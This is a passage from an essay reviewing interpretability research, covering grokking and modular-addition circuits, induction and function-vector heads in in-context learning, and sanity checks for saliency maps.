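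The ablations are more convincing than the good fits because they test whether the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

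Individual neurons fit the pattern a little less closely. A formula using a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm, with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

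The idea seems to have come from the experiments. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Tom Lieberum built a minimal version of the task and found the surprising periodic patterns, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. The trigonometric identities are school mathematics, but nobody had a reason to look for them in the network until the patterns were found.

### Three phases in place of a jump

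In 2022, in work on a different task, Boaz Barak and colleagues introduced the progress measure, a quantity that improves smoothly before a network's behaviour visibly changes. They derived their measure from theory, whereas Nanda and colleagues built two from the circuit they had found.

*Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. If it falls while the ordinary test loss stays high, the circuit is already forming but something else is making the answers wrong. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies, and rises as the network starts to rely on the circuit.

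Plotted over the whole of training, these measures divide it into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The training loss and excluded loss fall; the network does not use the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly drops |

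The jump in accuracy therefore comes at the end of a long, gradual change, when the network loses the memorised solution that had been interfering with a working circuit. This is a good example of experiment dissolving a confusion. People had been asking about a special event, and measurements showed that their question wrongly assumed there was one.

Still, the measurements depended on knowing the algorithm first. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. They also say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures are specific to small networks on this one task, so it is unclear how much of the approach would work on large models.

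Describing the phases doesn't explain why the circuit forms. Nanda and colleagues offered an explanation, which they labelled as speculation. Memorising takes more weight for every extra example, while the general algorithm takes the same amount however many examples there are, so with enough data the algorithm needs less weight. Their experiments with different amounts of data fit this explanation. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised straight away, those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 10% or 20% had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. None of the networks grokked without weight decay or some other pressure towards simple solutions.

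Vikrant Varma and colleagues used this kind of explanation to make predictions. In their account, which Barez and colleagues summarise, a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever achieves more with smaller weights. If so, a network that has already generalised should return to memorising when trained further on a small enough dataset ("ungrokking"), and a dataset of intermediate size should produce late but only partial generalisation ("semi-grokking"). Both effects were then observed, which supports the explanation more strongly than the original curves do because the predictions came first.

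### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues claimed to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. A few months later, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and argued that some of them used a different algorithm. The paper compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. Constant weights can't multiply anything by a quantity that depends on the input, so the second network needed another way to carry out step two.

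Zhong and colleagues called the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. To add 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock face, the Clock adds their angles, 300° and 90°, and gets 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two positions. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, and doubling that gives 30°. The numbers 9 and 4 have the same sum, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Doubling that gives 390°, which is again 30°. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to identify the line.

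In symbols, the midpoint is

(Eₐ + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

where *Eₐ* and *E_b* are the positions of *a* and *b* on the circle. The sign of the first factor says which side of the centre the midpoint is on. An absolute value removes the sign, and a ReLU network can compute absolute values easily. The angle can be doubled with the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*. The score for answer *c* comes out as

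|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. The Pizza has trouble when *a* and *b* are opposite each other on the circle, because the factor is then zero. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. A network can reduce this problem by using several circles, because pairs that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their constant-attention network to a single circle, it was 32.8% accurate, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

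*The Clock and the Pizza* tested which of two formulas better fit a network with constant attention. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the network's outputs, and the Pizza formula, which has an extra factor that depends on *a* − *b*, explained about 99%. The score of the right answer depended strongly on *a* − *b* in that network but much less in the standard one. As the strength of attention was varied gradually between the two designs, the networks switched fairly sharply from one pattern to the other. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched.

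Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy passed their test for circular embeddings. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The threshold was strict, so some of the networks that failed may have had nearly circular embeddings, but Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks for later.

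The dispute between Clock and Pizza took a surprising turn in 2025. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reported that in all the designs they tried, most first-layer neurons receive a very simple input before the ReLU, one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

Here φ and φ′ are constants that shift the two waves. This input contains none of the products the Clock needs. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several members of the same team, proves that if the two shifts are always equal, the neurons of one frequency together encode the Pizza's midpoint. If the shifts are independent, the neurons encode the two positions separately, which gives a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Under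 the theorem's assumptions, the Clock's arrangement can't occur.

They then downloaded a "Clock" and a "Pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the disc of midpoints expected for the Pizza. The activations of both also depended on the distance between *a* and *b*, the property that had distinguished the Pizza from the Clock.

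The best evidence against two separate algorithms came from studying the neurons of existing networks in groups instead of one at a time, with a theorem establishing which shapes were possible. Training more networks and scoring them with the 2023 measures would probably have produced a more detailed map of the border between Clock and Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared hundreds of circuits after they had worked out what to compare.

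Whether this settles the matter depends partly on what counts as the same algorithm. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared do differ in their outputs and in how those outputs respond to small changes in the embeddings. The newer work doesn't invalidate those measurements, but it shows that both networks give their neurons the same kind of input. It weakens the original claim of full understanding mostly at step two. The circular embeddings and the cosines at the output have held up well in networks of this kind, but the ReLU appears to do much of the multiplying that Nanda and colleagues attributed to attention. A formula containing products can fit a neuron's activation well without showing which part of the network computed them.

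### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is a simple example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule has to satisfy a few conditions. For example, it must be possible to undo every combination. Another group consists of the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

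*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks learn all such groups in the same way. It drew on representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns a matrix ρ(*a*) to each element *a* so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). In this account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*abc*⁻¹). The trace is largest when *c* = *ab*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), so the 2023 algorithm for modular addition is a special case.

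Similar evidence came from a network trained on the 120 shuffles of five items. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its outputs, and keeping only that part lowered the test loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues took this as support for a weak form of universality, in which networks share general principles but differ in which representations they learn and in what order.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and described a different mechanism. As McCracken and colleagues summarise it, the networks had learned circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. Among the numbers modulo 6, for example, the blocks {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets. Among shuffles, all those that move the first object to third place form one coset.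 McCracken and colleagues regard this result as refuting the claim that all networks use the matrix algorithm.

Both accounts could seem right for a mathematical reason. The two representations that Chughtai and colleagues found are called "sign" and "standard". The sign representation distinguishes even shuffles from odd ones, and these two sets are cosets. The standard representation is closely related to the tables that record where each object goes, whose entries mark cosets such as "first object to third place". A network that detects these cosets would therefore show traces of exactly these two representations, whether or not it multiplies any matrices. Measuring the variance explained and ablating the output can't distinguish the two mechanisms, even across more networks. Stander and colleagues had to look more closely at how the network computes its answer.

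### One account for all of them

McCracken and colleagues tried to find one description that fits the Clock, the Pizza and the cosets. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The numbers that satisfy each condition form a coset, and the answer is 10, the only number in both cosets.

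This can't work exactly for a prime such as 113, which has no factors except 1 and itself. The researchers therefore defined an approximate coset, a run of numbers separated by a fixed step. For 100 + 50, the scores at frequency 14 are highest for 37, slightly lower for 29 and 45, and lower again for 21 and 53, in steps of 8. At frequency 35 the step is 42, so the next-best answers are 79 and 108. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different approximate coset, and 37 scores highest in all of them.

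The way the researchers arrived at this concept is good evidence for the optimistic view, because their experiments led them to a new idea rather than only helping them choose between existing ones. They had expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus has suitable factors, and early experiments seemed to confirm this. But the networks often learned only one frequency that matched a factor, along with others that did not. The researchers found no meaningful difference in behaviour between the two kinds of neuron, which led them to relax the definition of a coset.

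McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed to put the right answer clearly ahead of its rivals grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every rival by 0.4, on a scale where each frequency contributes at most 1. When they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically. In networks with one to four layers, they could usually replace the first-layer neurons with simple waves without losing accuracy. Deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula.

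The word "universal" in their title is perhaps too strong for this result. An approximate coset can have almost any length, and a simple wave is always positive on some run of evenly spaced numbers. So once the neurons are simple waves, the coset description follows from a theorem and no experiment could count against it. Experiments could have refuted the claims that the neurons are simple waves and that the number of frequencies grows slowly. The coset description is also general enough to cover networks that differ in ways that mattered to Zhong and colleagues. Researchers have to choose which level of description counts as *the* explanation, and the field has no agreed formal standard for choosing. McCracken and colleagues offer the extension to all groups only as a conjecture, since they tested cyclic groups themselves and relied on Stander and colleagues for shuffles.

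*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) treats the circular arrangement as a robust finding across many studies and cites it as evidence against neural collapse, a general theory of classifiers which predicts that the network will spread the 113 answers over 112 dimensions instead of two. It adds that the output layer typically becomes organised before the embeddings settle, a detail that the three phases leave out. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks trained on group operations also learn general facts about groups. Linear classifiers could reliably tell which elements belonged to certain subgroups, and there were hints that the networks had learned that order doesn't matter in modular addition. But the researchers could not extract the identity element, the one that changes nothing, such as 0 in addition. That failure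 is hard to interpret, because a network can add 0 correctly without treating it as special, and nobody has said precisely what having the concept of an identity would amount to.

One-layer networks without a learned embedding use all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding an embedding or more layers cuts the number used to a handful. McCracken and colleagues were the first to show how to cause this change, but they don't know why it happens. They also don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, and they suspect that finding out will take a careful mathematical argument about the ReLU.

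## Induction heads and in-context learning

The networks that learn modular addition do nothing else, so findings about them may not carry over to language models. Induction heads are a better test, because researchers worked out how they operate in small networks and then found them in large language models too. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B.

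*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the ability of a language model to learn from its input without any change to its weights. The discovery of the heads has held up well, but the larger proposal has not, mostly because people use "in-context learning" for more than one thing.

### Copying with two heads

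An attention head computes three lists of numbers at each position, called the query, key and value. The better a position's key matches the current position's query, the more of its value the head copies to the current position.

Suppose a text begins "Mrs Dursley smiled" and "Mrs" appears again at position 10. If each word is one token, the model can predict "Dursley" in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the position after it. Position 2 now holds both its own token, "Dursley", and the information that "Mrs" came before it.
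2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 10 from the current token, "Mrs", and its keys from the information about preceding tokens. The best match is position 2.
3. The head copies "Dursley" from position 2 and raises its score as the next token.

The induction head needs the output of the previous-token head, which must be in an earlier layer, so ordinary one-layer models don't develop induction heads. The procedure is the same for any two tokens, so it also works on pairs that never occurred in training.

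Anthropic's researchers discovered the circuit in 2021, in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Olsson and colleagues recall that they first used the term "induction head" loosely, for "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together". By 2022 they wanted to find the heads in larger models, whose weights they could not interpret in the same way, so they defined them by behaviour. In the test, the model receives the same list of random tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that came next the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). Because the tokens are random, familiarity with common phrases doesn't help.

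If the list has *s* tokens, position *s* + *i* repeats token *i*, so an induction head's weight there should go to position *i* + 1. A common measure of prefix matching is the average of that weight:

score = (1/(s − 1)) × Σᵢ (weight from position s + i to position i + 1), for i from 1 to s − 1

This definition does not specify the mechanism, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different one in GPT-2. In this mechanism, an early head at the second "Mrs" finds the first "Mrs" and copies its position number. The later head shifts the number by one and attends to the resulting position.

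### The score and the bump

Olsson and colleagues distinguished two meanings of in-context learning. The first is *few-shot learning*, in which a model is given a few solved examples of a task and then a new case. For example, given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", the model should answer "maison". The second, broader meaning is that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones, because it has more text to go on. The researchers chose the broader meaning because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they admitted that it doesn't isolate particular abilities.

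The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Their score compares the average loss at two positions. With the sign reversed, so that a higher number is better, it is:

in-context learning score = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

In models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 early in training, rose abruptly to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5.

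The rise came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. The training loss also had a visible bump, where it briefly fell faster instead of continuing to level off. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

### Six arguments for a larger role

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments that induction heads provide most in-context learning in transformers of any size. One is that induction heads form during training at the same time as in-context learning improves. The predictions that changed during that period were also the ones induction heads should affect. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name recurred. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

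They also changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous position's key:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Training sets the number α, and the function σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. A single layer can then match on the preceding token without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models did show the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

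In small models, the researchers could ablate heads. In those without MLPs, induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning, as measured by the researchers' score.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that do more than copy. One also helped with translation. It looked back at an earlier version of the sentence in another language and attended to the word that should come next. Another head worked on lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These examples fit a looser rule, in which the head matches similar tokens as well as identical ones.

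The other two arguments are more theoretical. One is that anybody who understands the mechanism can see that it should help with later tokens. The other is that the measurements look much the same in small and large models, so the mechanism is probably the same too. The researchers rated each argument as support for the claim that induction heads provide *most* in-context learning:

| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Large models |
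|---|---|---|
| The heads and the score rise together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the keys moves both | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads lowers the score | strong, causal | no rating |
| Some heads do more than copy | no rating | plausibility |
| The mechanism should help | weak, mechanistic | no rating |
| Small models resemble large ones | no rating | analogy |

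Almost all the causal evidence comes from small models. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, but none on their full-scale models, and they had only 14 or 15 training snapshots of those models. They also pointed out that the timing might have another explanation, that perhaps models learn at that moment to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

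MLPs complicate the ablations even in small models. In the eight small open models that *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examines, removing the MLP from the layer with the strongest induction head harmed copying about as much as removing the head, or more. The head clearly matters, but the ablation doesn't show that it is responsible for most of the copying.

Oddly, the score after the abrupt change was also nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues listed this among their unexplained curiosities. The large model predicted better at every position, but most of its advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. By this measure, the large model was no better at in-context learning than the tiny one. That is hard to accept if in-context learning means picking up a new task from examples, so in hindsight the result was a good reason to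 doubt that the score measured that ability.

### Why the heads appear suddenly

Later work on small networks explained much about how induction heads form. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on an artificial task. The network received two handwritten characters with random labels, then one of the characters again, and had to give that character's label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so memorising them did not help. The networks first learned to guess between the two labels, which made them right half the time. After a long plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

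To find out what caused the jump, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the computation at their ideal values throughout training, a method they call clamping. They identified three parts: passing on information about the previous token, matching it with the current token, and copying the label to the output. When they clamped any two of these, the network learned the third fairly smoothly. The jump appeared only when the network had to learn several parts together.

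A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Suppose the output is the product *abc*, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². Training then increases *a* at a rate proportional to (1 − *abc*) × *bc*. If all three numbers are 0.1, this is about 0.01. If *a* is 0.1 but *b* and *c* are 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as large. Improving one part reduces the loss very little while the others are poor, so progress is slow at first and then very fast. As with grokking, gradual changes inside the network produce a sudden change in its behaviour.

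This account also explained why some data delayed the jump. More characters slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that copying was easy and concentrated on matching.

Singh and colleagues also found that ablation can understate a head's importance. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, although that head was enough for 98% accuracy when it was the only one left in its layer. The weaker heads made up for its absence. Someone who removed heads one at a time could therefore conclude that none of them mattered much.

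### From copying to counting

An induction head that copies one earlier token is of limited use when the same token has been followed by different tokens. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a new chain with its own probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the sequence.

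Here there is a known right answer. Suppose there are *k* possible symbols, symbol *i* has had *Nᵢ* successors so far, and *cᵢⱼ* of them were symbol *j*. If all sets of probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate that *j* comes next is:

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

Suppose there are three symbols, and *a* has been followed by *b* three times and by *c* once. The estimated probabilities of the next symbol after *a* are then 4/7 for *b*, 2/7 for *c* and 1/7 for *a*. Transformers with two attention layers came close to the best possible performance, but one-layer transformers did not. The second layer attended to *all* the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, so its output reflected how often each had come next.

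The networks learned this in stages. They first treated all symbols as equally likely, then used each symbol's overall frequency in the sequence, and finally took the current symbol into account. When Edelman and colleagues chose chains in which overall frequency was uninformative, the networks skipped the middle stage and learned faster, so the simpler strategy may delay the better one. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) extends the comparison with counting by showing that trained two-layer circuits can blend evidence from longer and shorter matches, much as older statistical language models did for rare phrases.

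These experiments made the idea of an induction head more precise and more general. But they concern prediction from patterns in a text, and Edelman and colleagues call few-shot learning "only a special case" of such prediction. A network that is very good at counting which tokens follow which may still be unable to infer from three examples that it should translate into French.

### Function-vector heads

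Two groups, led by Todd and by Hendel, had independently found another candidate mechanism for few-shot learning, the *function vector*. This is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers extract it from the outputs of certain attention heads while the model processes examples of the task. When they add it to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model tends to perform the task.

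Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in ten-example prompts so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.

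The researchers took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads in its model, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

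Because of this correlation, removing the most induction-like heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations twice, removing between 1% and 20% of heads, first by score alone and then while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts each, and the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500.

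| | Induction heads | Function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| When they appear in training (of 143,000 steps) | around step 1,000 | around step 16,000 |
| Few-shot accuracy after ablation, sparing the other kind | about the same as after removing random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | falls substantially |
| Loss difference after ablation, sparing the other kind | affected more, in models above 345 million parameters | affected less |

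In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. The gap in few-shot accuracy widened as models grew, while the gap in the loss difference narrowed.

Yin and Steinhardt could also explain why others had reached a different conclusion. According to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), Crosbie and Shutova found that ablating the top induction heads significantly harmed few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt found the same when they removed the heads with the highest induction scores, but most of the effect disappeared when they left the function-vector heads in place.

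Their comparison is slightly uneven. They selected function-vector heads because these heads improve few-shot answers, and induction heads because of where they attend on random text. So it isn't very surprising that removing function-vector heads harms few-shot accuracy more, even though the researchers used different tasks for selection and testing. It is more informative that removing so many induction heads did so little harm. But the function-vector heads that remained may have compensated, since they were fairly good at induction themselves and Singh and colleagues had shown how well a few heads can make up for missing ones.

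*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison on models that gained layers during training and models that reuse the same layers several times. Function-vector heads again mattered more than induction heads for few-shot learning. But these models relied on induction heads more than a standard model did, so the size of the difference depends on architecture as well as scale.

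### Training without a reward for copying

Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt saw heads whose induction scores rose early in training and fell as their function-vector scores grew, but none that changed in the opposite direction. They speculated that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

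Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something close to that in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model in the normal way and a second one with a modified loss. The second model was trained on the same text, but its loss left out the 31.7% of tokens that it could have predicted by finding an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. Learning to copy therefore did much less to reduce its loss.

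After 5,000 steps, the normal model was 93.7% accurate at continuing repeated random sequences, and the modified one was 13.3% accurate. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%. By the end of training, 12 of the normal model's 128 heads had at some point scored above 80% for prefix matching, compared with one in the modified model.

The researchers then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require the model to produce an answer instead of picking it out of the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. The normal model averaged 20.6% and the modified model 19.5%. For some tasks, the right answer often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded examples containing it, the normal model fell to 15.1% and the modified one rose to 22.1%, so copying helps on ordinary few-shot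 tests too.

The modified model never showed the abrupt rise in the loss-based score. When the researchers calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict, the normal model didn't show the rise either, and the two models did about equally well. The bump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to mostly reflect the model learning to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) also supports this, reporting that models with a purpose-built copying component developed four induction heads, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models of the same size.

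Function-vector heads still formed in the modified model, which is evidence against the idea that a full set of induction heads has to come first. Induction could still play a smaller role, because the training reduced copying without eliminating it. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison uses only one training run of each kind, although two further runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

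### One name for several abilities

The larger thesis from 2022, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, has mostly failed as a claim about few-shot learning. It has done better under the definition Olsson and colleagues used, which is the fall in loss from earlier to later tokens in the context. In all but the smallest models, induction heads affect this loss difference more than function-vector heads do, though nobody seems to have shown that they account for most of it in a large model.

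Olsson and colleagues clearly distinguished the two meanings of in-context learning before presenting any results, so experiments did not discover the distinction. But they did not know that the difference mattered, since they expected the two measures to go together on average. Yin and Steinhardt showed that different heads drive them. Similarly, people treated jade as one stone until chemists established that the name covered two minerals, though anyone could have suggested beforehand that there might be two kinds.

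This is conceptual progress, and it came largely from experiment. Researchers now know to ask separately about copying, falling loss and few-shot learning, rather than asking which mechanism is responsible for in-context learning as if it were one ability. They have partial answers to each question, and they know that a result about one is weak evidence about another.

Researchers needed larger models, a second measure and a rival mechanism to draw this distinction, and somebody had to suspect that the correlation between the two kinds of head was misleading. Running many experiments was not enough. Another 50,000 ablations in small models, scored by the loss difference, would have strengthened the original conclusion. Few-shot tests on the smallest models would not have helped much either, because both kinds of head matter there.

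Not everyone has adopted the distinction, either. Barez and colleagues limit the causal claim to the small model without MLPs and say that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* still treats Crosbie and Shutova's few-shot result as confirming what Olsson and colleagues found by measuring loss.

It is also unclear where the splitting should stop. Şahin and colleagues divide few-shot tasks into those that copying can solve and those it can't. They also list other proposed types of head, which copy whole words, extract relations or handle abstract variables. These may turn out to be versions of a few basic mechanisms, or "few-shot learning" may be a loose term for many unrelated ones.

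Function vectors do not settle this, because researchers identify the heads that carry them by their effect. Any head counts if its average output improves the model's answers enough, however it produces that output. By contrast, researchers can follow an induction head's work token by token. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) begins to explain how heads produce their output in one simple family of tasks, where the model must infer from examples what number to add. The paper traces this ability to a few attention heads and then analyses what individual heads compute.

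## Saliency maps and disentangled representations

People usually count the work on superposition, modular addition and induction heads as successful. Research in the 2010s on saliency maps and disentangled representations went less well, although researchers ran plenty of experiments on both.

These programmes show that exposing a confusion is different from resolving it. An experiment exposes a confusion when its results reveal that something is wrong with the question people were asking. To resolve the confusion, researchers also have to give the question a clear meaning, and the optimistic view of experiment requires both exposure and resolution.

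### How a gradient map is made

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that matter to a classifier's decision. A radiologist might trust an automated cancer diagnosis more if the map highlights tissue that also looks cancerous to them.

The simplest kind is the gradient map. To a network, an image is a list of numbers *x*, and the network turns it into a score *S* for each class, such as "bird". The map's value at pixel *i* is

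Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

The value of a saliency map at pixel *i* is the rate at which the network's score changes when that pixel changes slightly and the other pixels stay the same. A computer can calculate this rate for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, and the map shows larger values in stronger colours.

Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and they can miss pixels that affect the score. Suppose a score depends on one pixel's value *x*, with *S* = min(*x*, 1), and *x* is 2. Changing *x* slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, but setting *x* to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. Researchers invented many other methods to deal with such problems, and often judged them by whether the maps looked right.

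### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't rely on how the maps look. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and makes the map again. The second shuffles the training labels, trains a new network until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned.

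They ran the tests on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | takes the slope of the score at each pixel | passes |
| GradCAM | weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their gradients | passes |
| Guided Backpropagation | computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back | fails |
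| Guided GradCAM | multiplies the previous two maps together | fails |
| Integrated Gradients | averages the slopes between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the images | mixed |

In the mixed case, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the signs of the values, which distinguish evidence for "bird" from evidence against it, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately.

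The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that finds sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues partly explained this using a network with one layer of small filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges show up even if the weights are random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image have another problem with sparse pictures such as handwritten digits, because a black background stays black whatever the gradient is.

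This is a good example of a few experiments exposing a confusion. A map that highlights the bird doesn't necessarily explain the answer "bird", as people had thought, because a drawing of the bird's outline highlights it too. The idea behind the tests came from statistics, where researchers compare a result with what they would get if there were nothing to find. Theory also played a part, since Adebayo and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Weili Nie and colleagues, which found that Guided Backpropagation seems to partly reconstruct the input image.

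The tests can rule out a map but can't establish that it is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls the tests necessary but not sufficient.

### What "matter" could mean

Later researchers disagreed about the tests themselves. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that maps of pure noise do very well on these tests, because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also argued that a correct map should sometimes stay similar when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers ignore the surface of a lake, the lake is irrelevant to the output however much the later layers change. When they blurred parts of images, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effects on the output better than the plain gradient did, even though it had failed the sanity checks.

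*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the right area to highlight was known. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. The paper concludes that the original results depended partly on the task and notes that nobody knows the correct map in general.

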